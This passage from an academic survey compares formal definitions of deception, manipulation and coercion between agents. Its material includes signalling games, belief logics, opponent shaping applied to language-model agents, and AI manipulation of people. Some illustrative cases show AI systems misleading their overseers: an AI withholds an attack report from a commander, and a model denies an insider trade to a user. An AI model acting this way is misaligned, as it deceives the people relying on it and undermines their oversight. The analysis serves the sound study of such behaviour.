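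Acceptance depends on the stakes as well as on probability. In the war game, the target's best choice is to spare the sender whenever the sender is more likely to be strong than weak, so a target that is 51% sure the sender is strong accepts this as fully as one that is 99% sure. If sparing a weak sender instead gave the target a payoff of −10, a target that was 90% sure the sender is strong would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 from sparing and 0.1 from attacking, so it would attack. It would then accept that the sender is weak while considering this only 10% likely. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous scale of belief may measure deception more precisely than an all-or-nothing one.

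### The bluff, the submarine and the umpire

A target that knew the sender's type would attack weak senders and spare strong ones. In the equilibrium where the sender always defends, the target spares every sender, as if it knew they were all strong. It therefore accepts "the sender is strong" in every round, and is wrong in the 10% of rounds when the sender is weak.

A weak sender intends the target to spare it, because it would have been content to signal honestly if the target were certain to spare it. It also doesn't accept that it is strong, since it defends whether it is strong or weak. All three conditions hold, so a weak sender that defends deceives the target. This is true even though the target would also have spared it without any signal, which is why Skyrms's test and the regret formula miss this bluff.

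Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program. For every way the game's randomness can turn out, the program computes whether the sender intends the target's decision, whether each agent believes φ, and whether φ is true. The sender's policy is deceptive if all the conditions hold together in at least one of these cases. The check is exact in small games, but they warn that checking every case may become infeasible in realistic games.

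Ward and colleagues use two examples of honest error to show what the definition excludes. In one, a submarine signals the location of a minefield to another submarine over a noisy channel. Suppose the minefield is equally likely to be east or west, and noise reverses one message in ten. The mines are to the east and the sender honestly signals "east", but the target receives "west" and steers east into the mines. The target accepts something false that the sender does not accept, so only the condition on intention can exclude the case. The sender did intend to influence the target's course, but it intended the target to avoid the mines.

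The definition gives this result only if it requires the sender to intend the decision that the target actually makes. If a general intention to influence the target were enough, an honest sender would count as deceptive whenever noise reversed its message. The 2024 definition of intention by Ward and others supports the stricter reading because it applies separately to each setting.

The other example is a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is accurate 99% of the time. The ball is out, but the umpire sees it as in and calls it in. The umpire intends the player to act on the call, and the player accepts that the ball was in. But the third condition fails because the umpire also accepts that the ball was in, and would have called it out had they known it was out.

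The condition on intention also excludes systems that mislead at random. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A method based only on these results would classify the system as deceptive in the quarter of cases where it trades and doesn't admit it, although the second coin flip doesn't depend on what the user believes.

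To tell a language model apart from such a system, Shkolnikov suggests comparing two kinds of false report. Denying a trade that took place protects the model's gains, while admitting to one that never happened brings it nothing. If the model favours false reports only when they benefit it, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading the user contributes to its choice. Shkolnikov adds that the strategy may still have come from the prompt or the training data, so the result wouldn't show that the model devised it independently.

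### Where behaviour is a poor guide to belief

Ward and colleagues explain the submarine case by saying that the sender doesn't intend the target's false belief. But their first condition mentions only the decision, and none of the three conditions connects the false belief with what the sender did. Suppose a delivery robot wants its partner to take the side road, so it truthfully reports that the main road is closed. The partner's old map shows a charging point on the side road that no longer exists, and the partner would have waited if it had known the charging point was gone. The robot has no information about charging points. It intended its partner's decision, and the partner accepts something false that the robot doesn't accept. Under the three conditions, the robot therefore deceives its partner about the charging point.

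Requiring the sender to have caused the false belief wouldn't solve this. Before the report, the partner would have taken the main road whether or not the side road had a charging point, so by the behavioural test it had no belief about charging points. The report made the old mistake relevant to the partner's choice, and so counts as having caused the belief.

A better repair would require the sender to intend the false belief itself. The robot would then count as honest, because it wouldn't have taken the side road just to make its partner certain of the charging point. The bluff in the war game would still count as deception, because a weak sender would not need to defend if the target were certain to think it strong. However, this definition needs a variable for the target's beliefs, which the behavioural approach was meant to avoid.

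The sender's own beliefs raise a different problem. A sender that always defends can see its type, but by the behavioural test it has no belief about it, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. So Sahbane and colleagues write that a weak sender "does not believe that X = weak". The definition still works in the war game, because the third condition requires only that the sender not believe it is strong. The test works better in their betting game, where the sender's reports vary with the number it sees. When the sender misreports that number, its behaviour shows that it doesn't accept the number it reports.

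In other cases, the test gives a questionable result. Suppose a seller's instruments wrongly show that a faulty machine is sound. The seller says it is sound, and would have said so whatever the instruments showed. Under Carson's definition this is not deception, because the seller believes what it says. Under the 2023 definition it is, because the seller's statement doesn't depend on the machine's condition, so the seller counts as having no belief about it. The seller did not lie on this occasion, though an engineer might still welcome the result because the seller was prepared to lie.

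One remedy is to look at more of the agent's behaviour. A weak sender that defends might also call for reinforcements, which would show that it accepts it is weak. Asking the agent what it believes is less reliable. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a language model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10, reply only "DONE", and reveal the number several turns later. If only the final reply involves randomness, every run is in the same state when the final question arrives, yet the model may reveal different numbers in different runs. It can't have chosen each of these numbers beforehand, so its answer is not evidence of an earlier belief.

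The test can also fail to find a belief in the target. A traveller might lie about his age to a stranger on a train. If the stranger would behave the same way whatever the traveller's age, then by this test the stranger has no belief about it. Ward and colleagues require that knowledge would change the target's behaviour because an observer can then infer the belief. Deception therefore has to affect some decision in the model. An agent that gives an auditor false records doesn't deceive the auditor if the model ends before the auditor acts on them.

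A target that hedges may not accept anything false. In Fallis and Lewis's mating game, the male goes to the beach only because he doesn't know whether a female is terrestrial or amphibious. He would act differently if he knew which she was, so he accepts neither that she is terrestrial nor that she is amphibious. The second condition therefore fails, however much she gains from his uncertainty.

### A misleading truth and a double bluff

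Deception doesn't require a lie. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the examples of feinting in sport and leaving something out of a conversation. The 2023 definition covers such cases because it doesn't depend on what words mean.

A seller truthfully calls a worn machine "not broken" so that a credulous buyer will buy it. Let φ be "the machine is good". The buyer accepts φ because it buys the machine, as it would if it knew φ was true, and would have declined if it had known φ was false. The seller doesn't accept φ, and would have been willing to say "worn" if the buyer were certain to buy anyway. The seller therefore deceives the buyer. The buyer gives φ a probability of only one half, so few people would say that it believes, in the ordinary sense, that the machine is good. The case still counts as deception because the buyer accepts φ by risking its money on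 the machine.

In a double bluff, the sender tells the truth expecting the target to believe the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case. Yin has no girlfriend, but his friend Bolin suspects that he does. Yin wants Bolin to believe it, so he says ironically, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend." The encyclopedia notes that this is a lie under one definition of lying because the words are literally false, even though Yin isn't asserting them.

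Suppose that in a version of the war game, the sender can only announce whether it is strong or weak, and a suspicious target takes the opposite of each announcement to be true. A weak sender says "I am weak", intending the target to accept that the sender is strong and hold off, and the target does so. The sender itself doesn't accept that it is strong, because it would make the same announcement whatever its type. By the 2023 definition, the sender deceives the target with a true statement.

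### Logics that start from belief

Logicians usually take belief as given instead of deriving it from behaviour. Chiaki Sakama's *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* (2017) concerns how a speaker's words cause a hearer's beliefs to change. It classifies an utterance as "trustful" or "untrustful" depending on whether it is true, and as "truthful" or "untruthful" depending on the speaker's beliefs. The umpire's mistaken call is untrustful but truthful, while "not broken" is both trustful and truthful even though it misleads the buyer.

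In Sakama's epistemic causal logic, deception means causing a false belief, which a speaker can do by lying, bluffing, telling the truth or saying nothing. The basic definition doesn't require intention, though the logic distinguishes intentional deception from other kinds. It can also represent indirect deception, where false information passes from one agent to another. An agent that repeats a falsehood in good faith can therefore be part of the causal chain, whereas under the 2023 definition it doesn't deceive anyone.

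In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (2014), Sakama, Caminada and Herzig define several kinds of dishonesty in a logic of belief, intention and communication. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, models the hearer's beliefs but treats the speaker as an outside observer, so it doesn't need to represent the speaker's intention. In *The Many Faces of Deception* (2010), Sakama and Caminada define deception by commission and by omission in a logic of action and belief. They find that reasoning about deception is nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

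These logics can represent beliefs that never affect a decision, such as the stranger's belief about the traveller's age. They can also distinguish cases that look the same from outside, such as an umpire calling the ball in because of a mistake, a bribe or a guess. But someone has to supply the umpire's beliefs before the logic can classify the call, and the call alone doesn't reveal them.

### Planning with a model of the target's mind

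In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) model how an agent would plan a deception, taking both belief and intention as basic. They define deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something that the first believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal. The attempt need not succeed, but the deceiver must have a theory of mind, meaning a model of what the target believes and would infer. Otherwise, they argue, the target's false belief might just result from a random action.

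In their example, an agent called Donald wants an interrogator called Ivan to reach a false conclusion. Donald simulates what Ivan would infer from each possible answer and finds that a lie would work if Ivan believed it. It then estimates its chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in Donald (0.4), Donald's skill at judging that trust (0.8), and Donald's confidence in its model of Ivan (0.8), which gives about 0.26. A cautious Donald attempts deception only if the estimate is at least 0.75, so it tells the truth.

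Ivan is sceptical and disbelieves any agent if its trust in that agent is below 0.75, so it takes Donald's true answer as a lie and reaches the false conclusion that Donald wanted. A reckless Donald, whose threshold is 0.25, would have lied, and Ivan would have rejected the lie and avoided the false conclusion.

Sarkadi and colleagues call the first outcome "unintended deception", but it doesn't meet their own definition of deception because Donald had given up trying to deceive. They note that a deliberate double bluff would require Donald to reason about Ivan's mind at a higher level than their model allows.

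The model explains why the same agent lies to one target and not to another, which simply classifying the result would not do. But Sarkadi and colleagues choose the values for trust, skill and confidence by hand and leave how to calculate them to other work. Someone who heard only Donald's true answer couldn't tell whether Donald was honest, had decided that a lie was too risky, or was attempting a double bluff.

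### Misinforming as a basic action

*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) builds deception into the model as a type of action, and so avoids having to identify it. The model, called an adversarial causal decision network, is a causal graph that specifies which variables each agent can investigate, change or misrepresent. If an agent misrepresents a variable, the variable keeps its true value, but other agents that investigate it later see the fabricated value.

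Their main example is Mafia, a party game in which players have secret roles and vote to eliminate one another. Claiming to be the Detective, a role with the power to investigate others, doesn't give a player that power, but it may affect the vote. A player on the good team may also falsely claim the role to give the real Detective time to gather information. This benevolent lie would still be deception under the 2023 definition, which doesn't require the target to lose anything.

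Fritzen and colleagues add a search for the best sequence of actions, assuming that each opponent maximizes its own payoff. This lets an agent plan against deception as well as carry it out. For example, it might investigate a variable before its opponent can misrepresent it. The proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the game.

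The network also can't be used to discover that an ordinary action is misleading, because the modeller must first label the action as misinformation. For example, a weak sender that defends doesn't tamper with what the target sees. The target correctly sees a defence and draws its own conclusion. The network is therefore better suited to planning in games where the deceptive moves are already known than to finding deception in an agent's behaviour.

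### Verdicts on the examples

The table compares two intention-based definitions with two outcome-based ones. The intention-based ones are the 2023 definition, with intention assessed separately for each setting, and Sarkadi and colleagues' definition, on the assumption that each sender believes what its information supports. The outcome-based ones are the 2022 deception incentive and the definition in *AI Deception*, under which a signal is deceptive if it leads the target to form a false belief and act in a way that benefits the sender. The entries for this last definition rest on three assumptions: belief again means acceptance, keeping a target in a false belief counts as well as creating one, and the umpire benefits only when the player acts correctly.

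| Case | 2023 definition | Sarkadi and colleagues | Deception incentive | *AI Deception* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak sender defends, as all senders do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weak sender retreats, as all senders do | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An amphibious female sends the shared signal | No | No | Yes | No |
| A seller calls a worn machine "not broken" | Yes | Yes | Not defined | Yes |
| A weak sender uses a double bluff | Yes | Yes | Not defined | Yes |
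| An AI withholds an unread report that predicts an attack, prior below 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The SmartVault AI answers in coordinates | No | No | Yes | No |
| Noise reverses a submarine's honest message | No | No | Yes | No |
| An umpire makes an honest mistake | No | No | Yes | No |

In the equilibrium where every sender retreats, a weak sender would retreat even if the target were certain to spare it, so it doesn't retreat in order to influence the target. This is still deception under both outcome-based definitions, because the target would attack if it knew the sender's type, and the sender benefits from the target's false belief.

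The amphibious female benefits from influencing the male, but he hedges between two possibilities and doesn't accept anything false. This is deception only under the deception incentive, which compares his choice with the one he would make if he saw her type and doesn't require a false belief.

The deception incentive is undefined for the credulous buyer and the suspicious target, because neither responds optimally to the sender's policy. The other three definitions also apply to targets that reason badly.

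The two intention-based definitions differ on the withheld report. The AI prevents a launch by withholding it, and the commander wrongly accepts that the report doesn't predict an attack. The AI hasn't read the report and has no belief about its contents, which satisfies the 2023 definition's third condition. Sarkadi and colleagues require the sender to believe that the proposition is false, so their definition excludes the case. The definition in *AI Deception* includes it because the commander's false belief leads to a decision that benefits the AI. A stricter reading that also requires the two agents' beliefs to differ would exclude it, because neither has read the report.

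In the last three cases, only the 2022 test by Ward and colleagues detects deception, because its criterion is whether the target would have acted differently had it seen the truth. The definition in *AI Deception* doesn't mention intention, but it gives the same results here as the intention-based definitions. In each case, the sender gains nothing from the target's mistake: the SmartVault AI's reward doesn't depend on the human's guess, the submarine loses when its partner hits a mine, and the umpire benefits only when the player acts correctly. The 2022 test would still help someone trying to protect these targets, since each needs better information even if nobody set out to mislead it.

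## Manipulation and coercion

An agent can steer another without causing any false belief, for example by offering a bonus, voting strategically or threatening to withhold something the other needs. Researchers have called each of these manipulation, and the word has separate technical meanings in game theory, in the design of voting rules and incentives, and in machine learning. None of these meanings requires the influence to be harmful.

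### Changing another agent's payoffs

In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) identified four "reasoning patterns" in multi-agent influence diagrams, at least one of which must be present for an agent to care which action it takes. In direct effect, the action changes the agent's own payoff without going through anyone else's decision. In signalling, it conveys something the agent knows, and in revealing-denying, it controls what another agent sees. In manipulation, the agent affects another agent's payoff so that the other, seeing this, does something that benefits the first agent.

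Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, give a procedure that finds these patterns in a graph. Agent A's decision manipulates agent B if there is

1. a directed path from A's decision to B's decision, with no other decision on it;
2. a directed path from B's decision to A's utility;
3. a directed path from A's decision to B's utility that does not go through B's decision.

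Any other decisions on the last two paths must themselves be part of some reasoning pattern.

Suppose a client can offer a contractor a bonus of 3 for working hard. Hard work lowers the contractor's utility by 2 and raises the client's by 5. The contractor sees the offer, its effort affects the client's utility, and the bonus affects the contractor's own utility, so all three paths exist. Without the bonus, the contractor does the minimum and both get 0. With it, the contractor works hard and gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the client gets 5 − 3 = 2. The client has "manipulated" the contractor, even though the bonus leaves both better off.

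A weak sender that bluffs by defending in the war game is signalling, though its signal is uninformative. The bluff is not manipulation in Pfeffer and Gal's sense. The target's payoff depends only on the sender's type and the target's own decision to attack or spare, so the third path is missing. Their definition therefore excludes the clearest deception in that game but includes an ordinary pay offer.

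Some cases of the pattern involve deception. Antos and Pfeffer describe a principal who hires the same agent twice without knowing whether it is a good or a bad worker. The principal manipulates the agent by offering a higher price. The agent can also manipulate the principal, by working hard in the first round to look like a good worker and get a better offer in the second. Antos and Pfeffer call this deception, but it has the same graphical pattern as the price offer.

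Like the graphical test for intention, the patterns show what is possible. Pfeffer and Gal prove that whenever a pattern holds, some payoffs and probabilities would make the agent care about its decision. They also prove that the four patterns cover every decision an agent cares about, as long as all agents ignore information that makes no difference to them.

That last condition excludes some gullible targets. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes a card game in which player A sees whether a card is high, medium or low and sends a report to player B, who has to guess the card. A earns $10 if B guesses "high", $5 for "medium" and $1 for "low", whatever the card is. A has no reason to report truthfully, so none of the four patterns holds and B should ignore the report. But there is also an equilibrium in which A steers B's choice by always saying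 "high", which B always believes. B loses nothing, since any guess is right a third of the time, and A gets $10 instead of about $5.

*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) uses "manipulation" for something closer to revealing-denying. One player is cautious and compares its moves by the worst result it considers possible after each. In one example, the other player reveals information that leads the cautious player to move left instead of right, which raises the revealer's payoff from 2 to 3. When each player moves only once, information can change the cautious player's move only by raising the lower of its two guaranteed payoffs above the higher one, so the "manipulated" player chooses a move with a better guarantee than it had before.

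### Misreporting preferences

In mechanism design, which studies how to choose rules for agents with private preferences, an agent manipulates a rule by misreporting what it wants. For example, suppose five delivery robots vote on which depot to use, with ties broken alphabetically. Two rank the depots A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and the last ranks them C, B, A. If each robot votes for its favourite, A and B tie and A wins. But the last robot prefers B to A, so it gets a better result by voting for B, which then wins.

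The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that this problem is almost unavoidable. The theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from the voters' reported rankings, where at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, either one particular voter always gets its favourite of the options that can win, or some voter can, in at least one situation, get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

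The last robot hasn't influenced any other robot, since the others voted as they would have anyway. It has exploited the voting rule, and a program that counts votes has no beliefs to mislead. Manipulation in this sense therefore doesn't require a target, unless the rule itself counts as one.

The theorem shows that manipulation is possible, but not how much an agent gains or has to give up. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, study this for a regulator that pays people to make greener choices, such as taking public transport instead of driving. The regulator bases the payment on a person's profile, because some people need more encouragement than others. This gives people a reason to imitate a profile that earns more. Araldo and colleagues cite evidence that some people worked less to get a subsidy meant for the under-employed.

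In earlier models, the agent could report a false profile and the regulator would believe it. Araldo and colleagues' regulator infers the profile from past choices, so a manipulative agent has to keep behaving as if it had the false profile. The choices it gives up to do this are its cost of manipulation.

Suppose a commuter values a train trip at 1 more than the same trip by car. The regulator pays 3 per train trip to people who seem to prefer driving, and nothing to others. Over ten trips, an honest commuter takes the train every time and gains 10 compared with driving. A commuter who could falsely claim to prefer driving, and be believed, would gain 10 × (1 + 3) = 40. If the commuter had to drive four times out of ten to be convincing, the gain would fall to 6 × 4 = 24, which is still more than honesty yields. If the commuter had to drive eight times, the gain would be only 2 × 4 = 8,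 and honesty would be better.

Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much an agent can gain from manipulation. The limit falls as the profiles become harder for the regulator to tell apart. Uncertainty about which profile each agent has makes the payments less accurate, but it may help the regulator by discouraging manipulation. Their simulations with London travel-choice data illustrate the effect.

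The model describes human behaviour. An agent commits to one profile, real or false, and chooses with some randomness. Some earlier work let an agent pick a new profile each time, which Araldo and colleagues consider too pessimistic. That assumption may be safer for software agents, which could switch profiles whenever it benefited them.

A designer can sometimes remove agents' reason to misreport by charging them suitable prices. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does this when the designer wants to maximize the sum of the agents' utilities. It doesn't work here because the regulator wants to reduce things like emissions instead.

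### Shaping how another agent learns

If agents learn from experience, one can influence what another learns to do. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this, known as LOLA. Later researchers call the general idea opponent shaping, though the "opponent" may also be a partner.

A naive learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment and adjusts its own policy in whatever direction currently raises its return. A LOLA learner instead assumes that the other agent is about to take one naive learning step, and tries to make that step go in a favourable direction. If V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected returns and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to their policies, the first agent changes its policy in the direction

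∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where η is the assumed size of the other agent's learning step. The first term is the naive update. The second multiplies how much the first agent would benefit from a change in the other's policy by how much the first agent can affect that change.

Suppose, for example, that the second agent does the first a favour with probability *y*, and the first returns it with probability *x*. Each favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, so V₁ = *y*(3 − *x*) and V₂ = *y*(3*x* − 1). Both probabilities start at 0.5. The naive update for the first agent is −*y* = −0.5, because returning favours only lowers its own payoff. It therefore returns fewer, and once *x* is below one third, the second agent learns to stop doing favours. The LOLA update also includes the effect of *x* on the second agent's learning. V₁ rises by 3 − *x* = 2.5 per unit increase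 in *y*, and the second agent's gradient, 3*x* − 1, rises by 3 per unit increase in *x*. If η is 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75. The total update is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, so the first agent learns to return more favours.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and usually learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's last move. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reproduced this result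 closely, with averages of −1.98 and −1.04.

When a LOLA learner played a naive learner, the LOLA learner got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. The naive learner did worse than its partner, but being shaped still left it better off than in a game with another naive learner, where it would have got −1.99.

LOLA's original form is limited because it needs to know or estimate the other agent's policy and looks only one learning step ahead. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to being shaped itself. Later methods drop these assumptions and learn how to shape another agent by watching it learn over many games.

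Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied this newer approach to a small language model. In a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, two naive learners each got 1.00 per round. When a shaper played against a naive learner, the shaper got 3.96 and the learner got 0.10. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, then held it steady for a while, which kept the other agent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. In a stag hunt, where the best result requires both agents to take a risk, the same method benefited both, raising their average payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96 each. These agents could only choose between two fixed moves, so the experiment doesn't show what shaping through conversation would look like.

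The shaped agent can have accurate information about everything that happened in the game. Its mistake is to treat a changing partner as fixed. According to *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), shaping an agent's beliefs and shaping its learning have the same mathematical form. In both, the influencer calculates how its own policy will change an internal state of the other agent. In LOLA, that state is the other agent's policy parameters, and in the newer method it is a belief.

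### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

These technical meanings include much that nobody would object to. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for a meaning closer to the ordinary, disapproving one. They focus on AI systems that manipulate people without the designers intending it, and describe four elements a definition could include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

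A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. One way to test for this is to apply the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive to the person's behaviour. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive. Even without one, a system with random settings has a tiny probability of behaving in a maximally manipulative way, and a language model can pick up manipulative phrases from the text it learned to imitate. A designer can still reduce manipulation by removing the incentive for it.

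Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is looser than the causal definitions of intention. They see problems with requiring intent, because there is no agreed way to measure it, and with leaving it out, because the definition would then count accidents as manipulation. For example, a system that tries random actions during training may once do something covert, harmful and rewarding, and never repeat it. Some philosophers take a middle position, in which a manipulator must have an aim but may be merely reckless about how it achieves it. As with deception, whether intent is necessary depends on whether the definition is meant to judge the agent or to protect the person it influences.

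Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This division leaves out some familiar cases. Someone may recognize that a friend is making them feel guilty, resent it and still give in, even though the friend has hidden nothing, made no threat and offered no good reason. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, but warns against linking the two too closely.

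Specifying what the person must be unaware of is also hard. It could be how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that a system is involved at all. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any answer holds in every context. Most people don't know how a search engine ranks its results, and if that were enough, almost all influence by software would be covert. Asking people what they noticed doesn't resolve this, because they may be wrong about the system, and the question may prompt them to say they noticed something. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation more precisely, as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from the user. But this definition excludes a system that states its aim openly and then exploits a user's known weakness.

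A causal game gives an exact test for covert influence once the modeller has chosen a fact. The influence is covert about that fact if the target doesn't observe the fact and would have chosen differently if it had. This test again relies on a counterfactual observation, and it handles naive learners poorly. A naive learner is unaware that a LOLA learner is shaping it, but it has no way to use that information. Adding an information link would therefore not change its choices, so the test would not classify the shaping as covert.

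Awareness and autonomy are even less clear when the target is artificial. A language model may write that another agent is pressuring it and then comply, possibly for unrelated reasons. The model's goals come from its developers and from the instructions of whoever runs it, so it is hard to say whose autonomy the influence undermines. But covertness is easier to test in a program than in a person, because an experimenter can run the program again with the hidden fact revealed. The words that reveal the fact may have other effects too, as in the GPT-4 demonstrations of intention.

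*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts influence between language-model agents into persuasion, deception and coercion, with no separate category for manipulation. It classifies social pressure as a form of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as the part of persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases. Social pressure that gets around reasoning could therefore count as ordinary persuasion in the first study and manipulation in the second.

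The last element, harm, is not necessary if it means a bad outcome. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations because people tend not to change defaults, and many would call the result good. Akbulut and colleagues deal with such cases by separating process harm from outcome harm. In their account, manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines the person's reasoning, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. In their experiments with 10,101 people, how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour, which is a reason to measure the two separately. But if process harm follows from the definition of manipulation, it can't help to identify manipulation.

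Measuring outcome harm requires a baseline. A simple choice is the person as they were before, but people change anyway. A news service that keeps its readers informed would also count as harmful by this measure. Another choice is how the person would have changed without the system. For a recommender algorithm, this could mean random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's product or no platform. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but this would include a program that chooses exercises to teach a student mathematics.

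The table applies the four elements to cases from this section and earlier ones. It uses "intent" in Carroll and colleagues' looser sense, and "covert" to mean that seeing a hidden fact would have changed the target's choice.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Loss to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client offers a contractor a bonus | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| A LOLA learner shapes a naive learner | Yes | Yes | No | None, compared with a naive partner |
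| A weak sender defends in the war game | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 compared with knowing the truth, 0 compared with silence |
| A seller calls a worn machine "not broken" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 with either baseline |
| The SmartVault AI answers in coordinates | No | No | Yes | 0.5 compared with knowing the truth, 0 compared with silence |

Only the seller's statement has all four elements regardless of the baseline, and it is also deceptive. Carroll and colleagues regard deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation does not have to cause a false belief.

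### Threats, offers and the baseline

Coercion changes the target's situation without impairing its reasoning. Smith and colleagues define it as changing the incentives attached to a target's options by threatening and imposing costs. The target doesn't have to feel suffering, so the definition can apply to artificial agents, which may have tasks, tools and performance scores that another agent can threaten. Carroll and colleagues cite a stricter definition by the philosopher Allen Wood, in which coercion leaves the target with only one acceptable option.

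In Pfeffer and Gal's graph, threats and bonuses have the same structure. The influencer's action affects the target's payoff, the target sees this, and its response benefits the influencer. Telling them apart requires comparing the target's payoffs with a baseline, which is what it would have had otherwise. A proposal contains a threat if refusing it leaves the target below this baseline, and an offer if accepting it leaves the target above it.

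Suppose a robot needs to charge at a station that another agent controls. The other agent says the robot may charge only if it carries a parcel. Charging adds 5 to the robot's payoff and carrying the parcel subtracts 2, so the robot gets 3 if it agrees and 0 if it refuses. It therefore carries the parcel. The table compares each result with three baselines.

| Without the proposal, the other agent would have | Baseline | Carries the parcel | Refuses | Label |
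|---|---|---|---|---|
| let the robot charge for free | 5 | −2 | −5 | Threat |
| let it charge on half of all days | 2.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 | Threat and offer |
| not let it charge | 0 | +3 | 0 | Offer |

The robot has the same two actions, the same payoffs and the same best choice in every row. An observer who saw only the proposal and the robot's response could not tell whether this was coercion or a fair exchange.

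If recent behaviour sets the baseline, the other agent can also manufacture it by blocking the station for a week and then presenting access as an offer. A better baseline might be what the other agent would do if it had no use for the robot's help. A modeller can model this case by removing the link from the robot's decision to the other agent's utility. If the other agent would have let the robot charge in that case, its proposal contains a threat. But it might have refused anyway because electricity costs it something, even though the robot's owner has paid for access. The proposal would then be an offer under the causal baseline but a threat under one based on the robot's entitlements. Entitlements come from contracts, laws or moral views, and a modeller cannot infer them from the payoffs alone.

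Coercion also seems to require intention. In the war game, a weak sender defends only because the target plans to attack after a retreat. The target doesn't plan the attack to make weak senders defend. It would do better if they retreated, since it could then recognize and attack them. Calling the plan coercion would therefore be a mistake, even though its effects look like those of a successful threat.

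A threat can also be deceptive. If the agent at the charging station has no power to switch it off, the robot gives in to an empty threat. Smith and colleagues note that an influencer could combine threats and deception to make the target falsely believe it has no alternative.

Tit-for-tat, the strategy that LOLA learners usually find, has the same ambiguity as the charging station. Over many rounds, an agent facing it averages about −1 by always cooperating and about −2 by always defecting. Compared with a partner that always defects, against which the agent gets −2 at best, tit-for-tat counts as an offer of something better. Compared with a partner that always cooperates, against which the agent could get 0 by always defecting, it counts as a threat of a loss.

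## Telling strategic influence from cooperation

Teachers, advisers, trading partners and blackmailers all change what someone else does. A designer who wants artificial agents to work together needs a test that rules out blackmail but allows the other kinds of influence. Checking whether the agents share a goal isn't enough, because people with identical interests sometimes lie to each other when the lie benefits them both, and agents with different interests often bargain without deceit. By contrast, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a model of agents that reason about each other, assumes that an agent influences a partner with the same goal mostly by revealing information, because it has no incentive to hide or falsify any.

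There are four natural candidates for such a test. Influence is acceptable if it meets a condition of

1. *truth*: the target's decision would still be a best response if the target also saw everything the influencer had observed, with the influencer's policy unchanged;
2. *no loss*: the target's expected payoff is at least as high as it would be without the influence;
3. *sincerity*: the influencer believes every message it sends that has an accepted meaning;
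4. *publicity*: the target's policy would still be a best response if the target knew the influencer's policy.

### Seeing what the influencer saw

The truth test resembles the deception incentive that Ward and colleagues defined in 2022, except that the target sees what the influencer observed instead of the facts. This change keeps the test from flagging honest mistakes. For example, if a tennis umpire mistakenly calls a ball in, a player who had seen what the umpire saw would also have treated it as in.

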